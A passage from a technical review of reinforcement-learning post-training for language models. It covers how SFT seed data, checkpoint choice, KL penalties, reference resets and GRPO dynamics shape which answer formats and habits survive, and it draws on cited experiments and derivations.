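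The experiments also show that common prompts can crowd out rare ones during RL. Adding 1,000 easy problems to the 256 hard ones cut the success rate on the hard problems from 13.6% to 2.2%, because the easy problems supplied most of the early rewards and progress on them interfered with learning the hard ones. With hints, the success rate on the hard problems stayed at 14.0% even when the easy problems were added. Common remedies for weak exploration, such as a bonus for higher entropy, did not make more of the hard problems solvable.

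In *From SFT to RL*, Li, Yu and Wang (2026) varied the length of SFT. They trained Qwen3-4B to find security flaws in C and C++ code, using reasoning written by the larger model DeepSeek-R1. Each test pairs flawed code with its repaired version, and the model must find the flaw in the first and recognise that it is gone from the second. RL without SFT did much worse than RL after it. But RL after five passes over the seed data ended 9.1% lower, in relative terms, than RL after three. The chance of at least one success in eight attempts also fell sharply, which fits a loss of variety in what the model tried.

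DPO's score, by contrast, kept improving with more SFT and was 34.9% higher after five passes than after one. DPO's answer pairs are fixed before training, so it does not rely on the model producing new answers. The best amount of SFT may therefore depend on the kind of training that follows it.

But a low success rate at the start doesn't make a prompt useless. When Li and colleagues removed all code pairs on which the seeded model failed all eight attempts or succeeded in all eight, the final score fell from 18.8% to 16.0%. The model would probably have started to succeed on some of the removed pairs as it improved, so measuring coverage only once, before RL, can understate what the model could learn during a run.

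### Choosing a checkpoint

Developers often save several versions of a model during SFT and start RL from the one with the highest test score. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, trained hundreds of models of up to 12 billion parameters to test this practice on maths. With Llama 3 8B, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the score after RL. With Mistral-NeMo 12B, the SFT score improved for up to four passes over the same seed data, but the score after RL stopped improving at two. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, SFT substantially raised the score before RL but lowered the score after RL.

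A seed set skewed towards short examples can look better than a random one until RL is over. Mistral-NeMo improved faster in SFT when trained on the shortest examples than on a random selection, but it ended up clearly worse after RL. Short examples resemble what the model already writes, so they are easy to learn but give it fewer new ways of reasoning for RL to reward.

Kang and colleagues found two measures that predict results after RL better than the ordinary SFT score does. The first is the loss on held-out examples, which rises when the model starts to memorise its seed data. The second is pass@k with a large k, which detects right answers that the model gives only rarely. It comes close to measuring coverage, which matters because RL largely works by turning occasional successes into reliable ones. These measures explained up to 50 percentage points more of the variation in results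 than the SFT score did. In most of their experiments, though, two passes over half the data gave better results after RL than one pass over all of it, so repetition is not always harmful.

SFT can also be designed with RL in mind. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces PEAR, a method that gives some tokens in the seed examples more weight than others to account for the mismatch between the source of the examples and the model being trained. After identical RL, models seeded with PEAR scored higher on competition maths than models seeded with ordinary SFT, and the gain was largest where the mismatch was greatest. This shows that how a model is seeded affects the result of RL, but not that a high SFT score is a bad sign in itself.

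RL can also repair some of the damage from long SFT. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, trained models on a card game where the player combines four numbers to make 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In a second test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, which a model that had learned arithmetic should handle unless it had overfitted to the training rule. Accuracy under the changed rule peaked early in SFT and then declined, even as accuracy under the familiar rule kept rising.

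The researchers then started RL from many checkpoints of a Llama model. RL recovered some of the lost ability, but only from checkpoints 420 to 1,200, where the model was right roughly 40% to 80% of the time under the training rule. Outside that range, nearly all attempts earned the same reward, and the updates became unstable or carried little information. Many hands of cards have several correct formulas, and part of the recovery may come from RL rewarding all of them, whereas SFT raises the probability of the recorded one at the expense of the others.

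Even within the favourable range, RL rarely beat the best early checkpoint. That comparison gives the early checkpoint somewhat of an advantage, because the researchers identified it from its score on the changed rule, which a developer would not normally have. Jin and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested Qwen2.5-7B, trained on maths with SFT and then RL, on six benchmarks outside maths. Its average fell from 55.3 at the early peak to 51.1 at the end of SFT, then rose to 54.6 after RL. Truthfulness regained most of its loss and general knowledge ended above its earlier level, but instruction following, which RL on maths did little to reward, fell from 61.4 to 52.1 and recovered only to 52.3.

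### Building a behaviour from parts

A model that never produces a complete solution may still be able to perform each step. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) show in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* that RL can sometimes combine such steps into a strategy the starting model practically never used. They pre-trained a small model on an artificial grammar with 20 symbols, in which each step either expands a symbol into a longer string or contracts a string back into its symbol. During RL, the model had to reduce a long string to one symbol within 256 tokens and was rewarded only for the final result. On the harder problems, the step-by-step route was too long to fit within that limit.

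The starting model solved none of the test problems in the two hardest categories, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After RL, it could solve problems in these categories within 16 attempts. It had learned to merge steps. For example, if "ae" contracts to "c" and "bc" contracts to "a", it could go directly from "bae" to "a". The pre-training data contained no merged steps, and they became more common than single steps only after about 12,500 rounds of training.

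This strategy depended on both the RL problems and the pre-training data. The step-by-step route fit within the limit in 60% of the RL problems, so the model earned rewards from the start and could practise on easier cases. The pre-training data also had to include several contractions in a row. When the researchers made such sequences less common but kept the overall share of contractions the same, the model largely failed to develop merged steps. This suggests that the order of a behaviour's parts in seed data can matter as well as their frequency.

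The result also held for Qwen3-4B, which Abdulsalam and colleagues trained to simplify logical circuits. SFT taught the model to remove one gate at a time. The researchers tested it on problems where a solution in single steps would not fit, with 40 problems at each of four levels of difficulty. Before RL, the model rarely solved any of them in 1,024 attempts per problem. After RL, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 at the four levels with 16 attempts per problem. In seven of nine cases, the RL-trained model also correctly applied a simplification that neither SFT nor RL had required.

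However, a model that can perform each step of a task may still be unable to combine the steps, even after RL. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, with 10 wrapping round to 0. All three models performed each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any test problems that combined them. After identical RL, two models still solved none, while the third, Gemma-3-1B, solved 47.6%. Gemma improved because it had sometimes succeeded before RL, which gave RL something to reward. In the training logs, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts.

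Seed data of only 100 examples that combined the operations was enough to help the other two models. After training on these examples, Qwen3-1.7B solved 6.4% of the test problems before RL and 45.2% after it. Qwen2.5-1.5B improved from 4.6% to 31.1%.

Qu also trained models that had never practised the second operation on its own. Those given 300 combined examples solved between 0.1% and 0.5% of the test problems before RL and between 17% and 40% after it, though they still almost always failed at the second operation alone. Those given only 100 combined examples solved none before or after RL. Complete successes before RL, even very rare ones, were therefore a better guide to what RL could achieve than mastery of the separate parts.

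## What the KL penalty preserves

Reinforcement learning can sample and reward a rare behaviour many times and still leave it rare. One possible cause is the KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from the seeded reference model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reason for the penalty, which is that a policy trained only to maximize a learned reward may exploit errors in the reward model. But a policy that stays close to the reference model may also keep that model's skews.

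### The optimum under a penalty

For a single prompt, let π(y) be the policy's probability of answer y, π_ref(y) the reference model's probability of it, and R(y) its reward. RL with a penalty maximizes

average R(y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the divergence KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the policy's own answers. The coefficient β is the price of one unit of divergence, in units of reward. The best possible policy is

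π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. This follows from rewriting the objective as β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). A divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, e^(R(y)/β) is the evidence from the reward, and the best policy is the posterior. As β increases, the evidence weakens and the best policy stays closer to the prior. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answers, and nothing in the objective preserves the fluency or variety of the original model.

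Dividing the formula for one answer, a, by the formula for another, b, removes Z:

π*(a)/π*(b) = π_ref(a)/π_ref(b) × e^((R(a) − R(b))/β).

Suppose the seeded model is nine times as likely to give a certain answer with an opening "Sure" as without it, and both versions score 1. The exponent is zero, so the ratio at the optimum is still 9 to 1. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out that this holds for every β above zero, so weakening the penalty doesn't make the rare phrasing more likely relative to the common one. The ratio is also the same under the forward KL divergence, which swaps the roles of the policy and the reference model.

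An entropy bonus does change the ratio. GX-Chen and colleagues derive that if the bonus has coefficient η, the best policy raises the reference probabilities to the power β/(β + η). When η equals β, the power is 1/2, so a ratio of 9 to 1 becomes 3 to 1. But the bonus flattens all the reference model's preferences in the same way, including any preference for clear wording over clumsy wording that scores the same.

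### When the rare answer overtakes

The rare answer becomes more likely than the common one when its reward is higher by more than β ln 9, or about 2.2β. The table shows this threshold for three values of β and the odds at the optimum for two sizes of reward advantage.

| β | Advantage needed to draw level | Odds with an advantage of 0.01 | Odds with an advantage of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 8.9 to 1 for the common answer | 5.5 to 1 for the common answer |
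| 0.1 | 0.22 | 8.1 to 1 for the common answer | 16 to 1 for the rare answer |
| 0.001 | 0.0022 | 2,400 to 1 for the rare answer | over 10²⁰⁰ to 1 for the rare answer |

GX-Chen and colleagues checked the threshold in a simulation with 100 possible answers. The reward had two peaks, with heights of 0.75 and 1.0, and the reference model made the lower peak about 6.7 times as likely as the higher one. The formula predicts that the preference flips at β = 0.132, and in the simulation it flipped between 0.15 and 0.10.

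With a small β and a graded reward, tiny differences in score determine whether a skew shrinks or grows. If a reward model scores the common phrasing 0.01 too high, then at β = 0.001 the optimum turns odds of 9 to 1 into about 200,000 to 1. A weak penalty therefore corrects a skew only if the reward model scores very small differences accurately.

With a verifiable reward, a habit such as writing programs covers many answers, some right and some wrong. If C and D are again the success rates of prose and programs, here for the reference model, adding up the formula over all answers of each kind gives

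final odds = starting odds × (C e^(1/β) + 1 − C) / (D e^(1/β) + 1 − D).

At β = 0.1 or below, the fraction is almost exactly C/D, the same as from filtering out wrong answers. A much stronger penalty matters mainly when the reward would otherwise correct the skew. If prose starts with 90% of the answers and succeeds 5% of the time, while programs succeed 70% of the time, prose ends with a 39% share at β = 0.1 and 82% at β = 1. If prose instead succeeds 50% of the time, its final shares are 87% and 88%.

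A fixed β also sets different target accuracies for hard and easy prompts. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calculates the β at which the best policy is right 90% of the time. It is 0.23 if the reference model is right 10% of the time and 0.45 if the reference model is right half the time.

### Paying more for rare answers

GX-Chen and colleagues turn the overtaking condition into a remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). If a good but rare answer needs an extra β ln 9 to draw level, the training program can add that amount to its reward. Each update has five steps:

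1. The policy samples a batch of answers, and the reward function scores them.
2. The program selects the good answers, meaning those that score at least a threshold τ.
3. The good answer with the highest probability under the reference model becomes the anchor, z.
4. Each good answer y gets a new reward, R(z) + β(log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)). The other answers keep their original rewards.
5. The policy trains on these rewards in the usual way.

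In the "Sure" example, the common version is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1. At β = 0.1, the rare version's reward rises to 1.22, which makes the two versions equally likely at the optimum.

The developer may not want equal shares. To end with 40% instead of 50%, the rare version would need a bonus of β ln 6, or 0.18. MARA also equalizes individual answers rather than habits, so a habit with more variants would end up with a larger total share. Long answers could also be a problem, because an answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. The log-probabilities of two long answers could easily differ by 50, which at β = 0.1 would mean a bonus of 5 on top of a reward of 1.

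GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA on three tasks. In the simplest, Qwen2.5-3B had to pick 1 or 2 at random and received a reward of 1 for either answer in the right format. Under the ordinary KL penalty, all but one of the runs converged on a single answer, mostly 1, which the base model already produced more often. With MARA, many runs gave the two answers about equally often and still learned the format.

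The benefits were smaller on realistic tasks. After training on chat prompts, Qwen3-1.7B gave 4.1 to 4.6 distinct kinds of answer per prompt with MARA, depending on the direction of the KL divergence, and 4.0 with GRPO. The standard errors were about 0.25, so the difference between 4.1 and 4.0 could be due to chance. MARA also scored higher on a reward model not used in training, but every method reduced one measure of semantic diversity below the untrained model's level. On each of two drug discovery tasks, a chemical language model found about 4% more unique high-scoring molecules with MARA. None of these experiments began with a deliberately skewed seed set, so the number task comes closest to testing skew correction.

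### Why a penalty may not hold the mix

Under the ratio formula, 1 and 2 would keep the base model's ratio at the optimum. Ordinary training instead settled on one number, so the runs probably went past the optimum and amplified the base model's preference.

The penalty does little to prevent this, because dropping a rare behaviour adds little divergence. Suppose a model starts with 90% prose and 10% programs, and the mix of answers within each type stays the same. Switching entirely to prose gives a divergence of ln(1/0.9), or 0.11. Raising programs to 40% gives 0.31, and switching entirely to programs gives 2.3. At β = 0.1, the penalty is only 0.01 of reward for giving up programs altogether and three times as much for correcting their share to 40%.

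*ARMOR* (2026) reports a similar weakness in practice. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B until just before its validation score began to fall, then used that checkpoint as the reference model and continued training with a KL penalty. The policy could still collapse onto a few shortcuts with little KL penalty, because the reference model already used them. At β = 1, the penalty discouraged all changes alike.

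Another reason, according to Dymetman, is that a network may be unable to represent the best policy. In a toy example, a model writes sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. The model chooses the last token based only on the middle one, so it cannot check the match directly. To be correct nearly every time, it has to concentrate its probability on a few sequences. At β = 0.2, training put 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on 000 alone. The starting model, restricted to correct sequences, would have given about half its probability to the other six.

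Large language models are far more flexible than this toy model, which demonstrates the mechanism but not how large the effect is in practice. However, Dymetman also saw a collapse at small β in a toy model that could represent the best policy. Starting from a solution found under a stronger penalty substantially reduced the collapse, so the outcome depends on the training path as well as the objective.

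The choice of prompts also limits what the penalty protects. GRPO normally measures divergence only on the prompts in the current run. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the penalty can then prevent forgetting on an earlier task only if the new prompts are close enough to the old ones. In a run with only maths prompts, the penalty therefore does not directly control how often the model writes programs for physics questions.

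### Runs without a penalty

If the KL penalty were the main thing keeping a skew in place, removing it should let the skew disappear. Many developers have removed it. Lambert lists three projects that ran RL with verifiable rewards and no penalty (β = 0): Open-Reasoner-Zero, Magistral and Skywork OR-1. DAPO, an open-source RL system, omits the penalty to allow more exploration during long reasoning, and the Chinese model GLM-5 was trained without it to speed up improvement. DeepSeek-R1 kept a version of the penalty. The technical report on Kimi K3, another Chinese model, doesn't mention one, and Lambert describes such quiet omission as the default for frontier models.

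Lambert broadly accepts the usual justification for removing the KL penalty, that a verifiable reward needs less protection against over-optimisation than a learned reward model. But removing the penalty only takes the reference model out of the objective. The run still starts from the seeded model and learns from that model's answers. The selection equation contains no fixed reference model, yet habits that succeed equally often keep their starting odds relative to one another. Dymetman notes that an objective without the penalty ranks all fully correct policies equally, so which one a run reaches depends on the starting policy and how training updates it.

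Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove in *RL's Razor* that, with rewards of 0 or 1 and under certain conditions, policy-gradient training without a KL penalty ends at the fully correct policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting one. If the model can represent any distribution, that is the starting policy with its wrong answers removed, so a 9-to-1 ratio between right answers stays the same. The proof assumes that the model can represent any mixture of two policies it can represent, or that its policies have a similar regular structure, which may not be true of neural networks. Rad and colleagues instead predict that under GRPO the most common kind of right answer takes over. The first theory predicts that the skew is preserved and the second that it is amplified, but neither predicts that removing the penalty removes the skew.

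Shenfeld and colleagues tested the idea by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, science questions and tool use. RL without a KL penalty improved the new skill while scores on unrelated tests stayed nearly the same. SFT reached similar scores on the new skill only with substantial forgetting. They measured whether the model kept its abilities, not whether it kept a skew, but staying close to the starting model would tend to preserve both.

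In a smaller experiment, a network had to label images of handwritten digits with any digit of the same parity, so any even label was right for a 4. SFT used labels from one arbitrary distribution over the right digits, while RL rewarded all right digits equally. RL caused less forgetting of a second task, classifying pictures of clothing. Across both methods, divergence from the starting model explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 71% in the language-model experiments. When the researchers chose SFT labels to minimize this divergence, SFT caused even less forgetting than RL. Forgetting therefore depended more on the distribution the model learned than on the algorithm. RL tends to stay closer to the starting model because it reweights the model's own answers.

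Punishing wrong answers does not seem to explain the effect. On the science questions, a version of RL that learned only from right answers stayed about as close to the starting model as GRPO did. A method that used wrong answers from another model drifted about as far as SFT did.

The size of the updates may affect forgetting more than the source of the training text does. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning*, tested this with distillation, in which a small model learns to match a larger one's token probabilities. They varied which model wrote the training text and kept the other settings fixed. At a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵, average scores on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At five times that rate, they fell by 11 to 14 points, whichever model wrote the text. In a finer comparison of learning rates on an arithmetic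 task, training on the large model's text usually caused slightly less forgetting.

This challenges explanations that credit the model's own samples alone, but it doesn't refute the result on nearby distributions. In distillation, the large model sets the target regardless of which model writes the text. In RL, the model's own samples help determine which of many right answers it learns, so they can also change the target. Piskorz and colleagues did find that, with reverse KL, training on the small model's own text transferred less of the large model's incidental style.

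Learning rate also affects how many weights change. In the distillation runs, 85% to 90% of the weights barely changed at the lower rate, compared with 52% to 60% at the higher one. Shenfeld and colleagues traced similarly sparse updates in RL to bfloat16, a number format that rounds away very small changes. With a more precise format, the updates were no longer sparse but performance was identical, so the unchanged weights are probably not what keeps the model close to its starting point.

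Short runs leave the model little time to drift. In *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), a light RL run raised accuracy on school maths from 44.8% to 47.2%, with average forgetting of 0.2 points. The paper also cautions against treating the size of the drift as the whole explanation. Two other training methods moved the model's outputs equally far by the paper's measure, but the model retained 95% of its earlier performance with one and 83% with the other. That measure was not KL divergence and the experiment was small, so the result only partly conflicts with the findings of Shenfeld and colleagues.

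This implicit anchoring can wear off over a longer run. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026) studies GRPO without a KL penalty on a fixed set of prompts. A group of answers gives no training signal if all of them are right or all are wrong, so the prompts that supply the signal change as the model improves. The model can then drift away from solutions it is no longer trained on, and if it stops sampling them, RL cannot bring them back.

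To isolate this effect, Shen and colleagues collected the attempts that earned a positive advantage in RL runs and used SFT to train fresh copies of the starting model on them, one in the original order and another in shuffled order. The original order caused more forgetting in all six combinations of model and task. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on coding, the final success rate on a prompt was on average 12.4 points below its best in the original order and 4.3 points below when shuffled. Pass@64 was 71% in the original order and 78% when shuffled. Replaying earlier successes during RL also reduced forgetting and left the model able to find more solutions. A rare but useful method could therefore disappear during a long run because the model was no longer trained on it, even if the reward never penalized it.

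### Why the model still moves off its seed data

RL can preserve a skew and still move the model a long way from its seed data. Niu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training*, prove that RL worsens the fit. They assume that SFT has matched the seed data exactly and that RL then reaches the optimum under a KL penalty. The loss on the seed data rises by

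log Z − (average reward of the seed answers)/β,

averaged over prompts. This is never negative, because the average of an exponential is at least as large as the exponential of the average.

RL does not always move the model off its SFT optimum, because the increase can be zero. If all the seed answers to each prompt earn the same reward, shifting probability among them does not raise the expected reward. A perfectly fitted model whose seed answers are all correct would therefore stay at that optimum and keep every skew in the seed data.

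The loss per answer can rise a lot even when the skew barely changes. In the example with 90% prose, where prose is right half the time and programs 70% of the time, the loss rises by about 4.1 at β = 0.1, but prose still has 87% of the probability. Nearly all of the increase comes from the model no longer giving the wrong answers in its seed data.

Niu and colleagues also tested the prediction on Qwen3-0.6B, which they trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical. The loss on held-out examples in the seed format rose as soon as RL began and eventually exceeded the base model's. But the loss depends on the exact wording of the recorded answers, so we can't tell from it which of the model's habits changed.

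### Resetting the reference model

In long runs, developers sometimes replace the reference model with a recent checkpoint, so the penalty no longer pulls the policy back to the original seeded model. *ARMOR* used the best checkpoint so far for this reason. Performance deteriorated rapidly when the original base model was the reference instead.

If each stage reaches its optimum before the reference policy is next reset, the reward factor e^(R(y)/β) applies once per stage, so n stages produce the same policy as one stage with a KL coefficient of β/n. Repeated resets don't change the ratio between answers with equal rewards, so any skew between them remains.

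However, a small advantage in reward can build up over several stages. Suppose a common answer is 9 times as likely as a rare one, but the rare one scores 0.05 higher. At β = 0.1, the common answer is still 5.5 times as likely after one stage. After five stages, the rare answer is about 1.4 times as likely as the common one.

Resets can also make an accidental loss harder to undo. If a stage happens to cut a behaviour from 10% to 1% and that checkpoint becomes the reference, the reward advantage needed to raise the behaviour to 50% at β = 0.1 increases from 0.22 to 0.46.

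## How reinforcement learning narrows output and which format wins

RL can greatly change how often a model shows a habit it learned from the seed data without bringing that share closer to what the developer wants. Suppose a model writes 62% of its solutions in one format and the developer wants 40%, a gap of 22 percentage points. If RL drives the format to nearly 100%, the gap grows to nearly 60 points. If RL drives it to nearly zero, the gap grows to nearly 40 points, although the change would have looked like a correction while the share was falling toward 40%. Both outcomes are narrowing, a loss of variety in the model's answers.

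### Three formats and one survivor

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) tracked this process in models they had trained from scratch, so they knew how much of each format the models had seen. The pre-training text included different amounts of three sets of worked answers and, in all but a few experiments, general documents about mathematics.

| Dataset | Examples | Format of the answers | Model that wrote them |
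|---|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 12.3 million | A Python function with a fixed name | GPT-3.5 |
| OpenMathInstruct1 | 1.8 million | Python code between special tags | Mixtral-8x7B |
| OpenMathInstruct2 | 14 million | Prose with a boxed final answer | Llama 3.1 405B |

The function name and the tags let a program sort the model's answers by format. For RL, Zhao and colleagues mostly used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older relative of GRPO that trains a second network to predict scores. The questions came from GSM8K, the school maths test, and an answer scored 1 if its final number was right, whatever its format.

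A 150-million-parameter model trained on all three datasets switched to writing almost nothing but TinyGSM-style functions in less than one pass of RL through the training questions. This switch coincided with the largest gain in accuracy. After RL, the most frequent of 64 answers was right about 5% more often. But pass@64 fell slightly towards the end, so the model could no longer solve a few questions that it used to get right occasionally.

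That run had a KL coefficient of 0.001. When the researchers raised it to 0.01, TinyGSM still came to dominate, but some prose answers survived. Pass@1 ended at about the same level, and pass@64 no longer fell. Removing the penalty gave much the same result as 0.001. The stronger penalty preserved some prose answers, but it does not steer their share toward the one a developer wants. Under GRPO, the model converged on TinyGSM even at 0.01. Zhao and colleagues suspect that this is because their GRPO code applied the penalty in the loss, while their PPO code applied it in the reward.

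Narrowing also occurred within a single format. A model pre-trained only on TinyGSM began RL using mixed styles of quotation mark around the comment that opens each function, and ended up using one style consistently. Python accepts either style, so the choice has no direct effect on the score.

### When the less accurate format wins

The 62% in the opening example comes from a 150-million-parameter model trained on TinyGSM and four copies of OpenMathInstruct1. Before RL, it wrote 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format. Within one pass through the questions, RL made the more accurate TinyGSM format dominant.

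Zhao and colleagues then doubled the OpenMathInstruct1 data from four copies to eight. The starting mix of formats was similar and TinyGSM answers were still more accurate, yet RL moved the model almost entirely to the OpenMathInstruct1 format. The model finished less accurate than the one trained on four copies, and its accuracy fell further near the end of the run. With GRPO, the same format won in each case, and the eight-copy model's accuracy collapsed and did not recover.

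These results are hard to explain if RL only filters out wrong answers. On a single prompt, filtering could raise TinyGSM's share from 28% to 99% while its rival's fell from 62% to 1% only if TinyGSM were about 220 times as accurate. Chen and colleagues' theory assumes that each pattern's success rate stays fixed. It correctly predicts that the more accurate format takes over completely in the run with four copies, but its prediction for the run with eight copies is wrong.

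Rad and colleagues predict that the most common kind of right answer wins, which could fit both runs. OpenMathInstruct1 starts with a 62% share and TinyGSM with 28%, so OpenMathInstruct1 supplies more of the right answers unless TinyGSM is at least 2.2 times as accurate. If the extra data made OpenMathInstruct1 answers accurate enough to bring that ratio below 2.2, OpenMathInstruct1 would win instead, even though TinyGSM remained more accurate. Rad and colleagues' equation describes GRPO without a KL penalty, so it only approximates these runs.

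Results from a larger model count against all of these explanations. A 1-billion-parameter model pre-trained on the same three datasets as the first 150-million-parameter model converged on prose during RL. Before RL, prose was its least common format and was less accurate than TinyGSM, so prose must also have supplied fewer right answers. After training on TinyGSM and four copies of OpenMathInstruct1, the larger model converged on the OpenMathInstruct1 format, whereas the smaller one had converged on TinyGSM.

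Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger model's greater capacity to answer correctly in prose. If so, the winning format depends on both its starting accuracy and how accurate it can become during training, and a format that improves quickly could overtake one that begins ahead. The format with the highest starting accuracy won in most of the 150-million-parameter runs, but a developer couldn't have relied on starting accuracy to predict the winner at both sizes.

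The training method affected the speed of convergence. In expert iteration, the researchers sampled 64 answers to each question, kept the distinct correct ones and fine-tuned the original model on them. Each later round did the same with answers from the newly tuned model. After three rounds, the mix had shifted only slightly towards one format. This is much closer to the filter account, because each round restarts from the original model and trains it on correct answers in roughly the proportions in which they occur. Accuracy also improved less than with PPO. One model that reached 60% with PPO was still below 45% after three rounds of expert iteration.

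In all these experiments, the skew was in the pre-training data, and Zhao and colleagues applied RL directly to the pre-trained models, without SFT. The worked answers in that data resemble ordinary seed data, and the models learned them by predicting the next token, as in SFT, so RL after SFT could plausibly favor one format over the others in a similar way. But seed data is usually far smaller than pre-training data and is the last data the model learns from before RL. These differences could change how often the model uses each format when RL begins and how well it performs in each.

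Whether RL converges on one format also depends on the task. In Krishnamurthy and colleagues' model, RL kept both forward and backward reasoning because each suited a different type of problem. In GSM8K, the model can use any of the three formats for any question, so the reward does little to keep more than one in use.

### How chance breaks a tie

The quotation marks are an example of a tie, in which competing habits earn the same reward. Under the selection equation, their odds stay the same on average, but a real update uses only a few samples, so the odds can still shift by chance.

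A small simulation shows how one of two equally common phrases can become more likely than the other. Suppose a model ends half its correct solutions with "The answer is" and half with "So we get", and that its wrong attempts run out of space before reaching either phrase. Each update uses a new question, on which six of ten attempts are right. The mean score is 0.6, so each right attempt has an advantage of 0.4. With a step size of 0.25, a plain gradient step adds 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1 to a phrase's logit for every right attempt that contains it. If the first phrase appears in *a* of the right attempts and the second in *b*, the update multiplies the odds of the first phrase by e^(0.1(*a* − *b*)).

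Six correct attempts will split evenly between the two phrases only 31% of the time, so the first update will probably favour one phrase. The table shows one plausible series of draws.

| Update | Average number of "The answer is" expected in six | Actual split | Share of "The answer is" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 4 to 2 | 55% |
| 2 | 3.3 | 3 to 3 | 55% |
| 3 | 3.3 | 4 to 2 | 60% |
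| 4 | 3.6 | 4 to 2 | 65% |
| 5 | 3.9 | 3 to 3 | 65% |
| 6 | 3.9 | 4 to 2 | 69% |
| 7 | 4.1 | 4 to 2 | 73% |
| 8 | 4.4 | 5 to 1 | 80% |
| 9 | 4.8 | 5 to 1 | 86% |
| 10 | 5.1 | 5 to 1 | 90% |

Luck matters most in the early updates. A split of 2 to 4 in the first group would have made "So we get" more likely to win. By the last few updates, an average draw splits 5 to 1 in favour of the leading phrase, so its lead no longer depends on luck. Real training takes much smaller steps, so the same change would need many more updates.

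*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* reports simulations of the same process, in which GRPO trains a model for 300 updates to choose among 20 outputs, three of which are right. When the three right outputs started out equally likely, a single one took over in each of the five runs. One output won three times and the other two won once each. When the starting shares among right answers were 41%, 32% and 27%, or 57%, 29% and 14%, the one that started out most common won every run. In this model, the winner is random only when the right answers start out equally likely. Otherwise the most common one is likely to win, and training amplifies the skew even though every right answer earns the same reward.

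The paper compares this to Pólya's urn, in which one repeatedly draws a coloured ball and puts it back with another of the same colour. It also derives that, on average, an update changes the log-odds between two right answers in proportion to the difference between their probabilities. An answer that becomes too rare to appear in most groups has little chance of recovering.

This feedback depends on what wrong attempts contain. In both simulations they contain none of the competing answers, so the leading answer is never penalized for being wrong. If wrong attempts instead used the two closing phrases in the same proportions as right ones, the penalties would cancel the rewards on average, and the leading phrase would have no built-in advantage. Its share would still drift by chance, and a phrase that became rare could stay rare for a long time because few samples would contain it. Many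 stylistic habits probably appear in both right and wrong answers, so for those habits the simulations may overstate how quickly a tie collapses.

According to Rad and colleagues, adding a penalty to the update for moving away from the previous policy removes the leader's average advantage, leaving only the random drift. Larger groups reduce the drift with or without the penalty, but they don't remove the feedback in plain GRPO. By contrast, the same equations predict that the most common wrong answer loses probability fastest, so the probability left on wrong answers becomes more evenly spread.

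An entropy bonus, an obvious remedy for this narrowing, rewards variety among wrong answers as well as right ones. When every attempt in a group is right, the bonus alone determines the update and can push the model towards errors. In tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the best bonus setting raised average pass@64 on four maths benchmarks only from 81.85% to 82.04%.

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* proposes a method that keeps the total credit for correct answers the same but gives more of it to the ones the model is less likely to produce. The method raised pass@64 on AIME 2024 by up to 10 percentage points and the variety of equations in correct solutions by up to 45%. It aims to give every correct answer an equal share, so, like MARA, it would not by itself produce a 40/60 split.

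Long runs may also lose accuracy as they narrow. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* describes sudden late drops in accuracy in Qwen and Phi models trained with GRPO and two of its variants, including runs with a divergence penalty. It attributes the drops to RL concentrating on one strategy when a varied set of problems needs several. The paper proves that a fixed KL penalty cannot prevent this concentration when the best strategy's reward advantage is large enough relative to β. The proof doesn't cover strategies with exactly equal rewards.

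Its remedy, Mesh Learning, has another model suggest several solution methods for each training question. The policy makes a separate group of attempts with each method, and an extra term in the objective keeps any one method from dominating. Mesh Learning improved accuracy over strong baselines by up to 13.4 percentage points on Qwen models and up to 11.5 points on Phi models. These gains support the idea that preserving several methods helps, but the suggested methods also give the model information that ordinary RL lacks.

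### Where variety is lost

RL is only one of the training stages that can narrow a model's output. In 2023, Kirk and colleagues found that RL from human feedback made answers less varied, both for a single prompt and across prompts. Later studies attributed the narrowing to SFT, DPO or the reward step, depending on the task. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared all the stages in Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released intermediate checkpoints.

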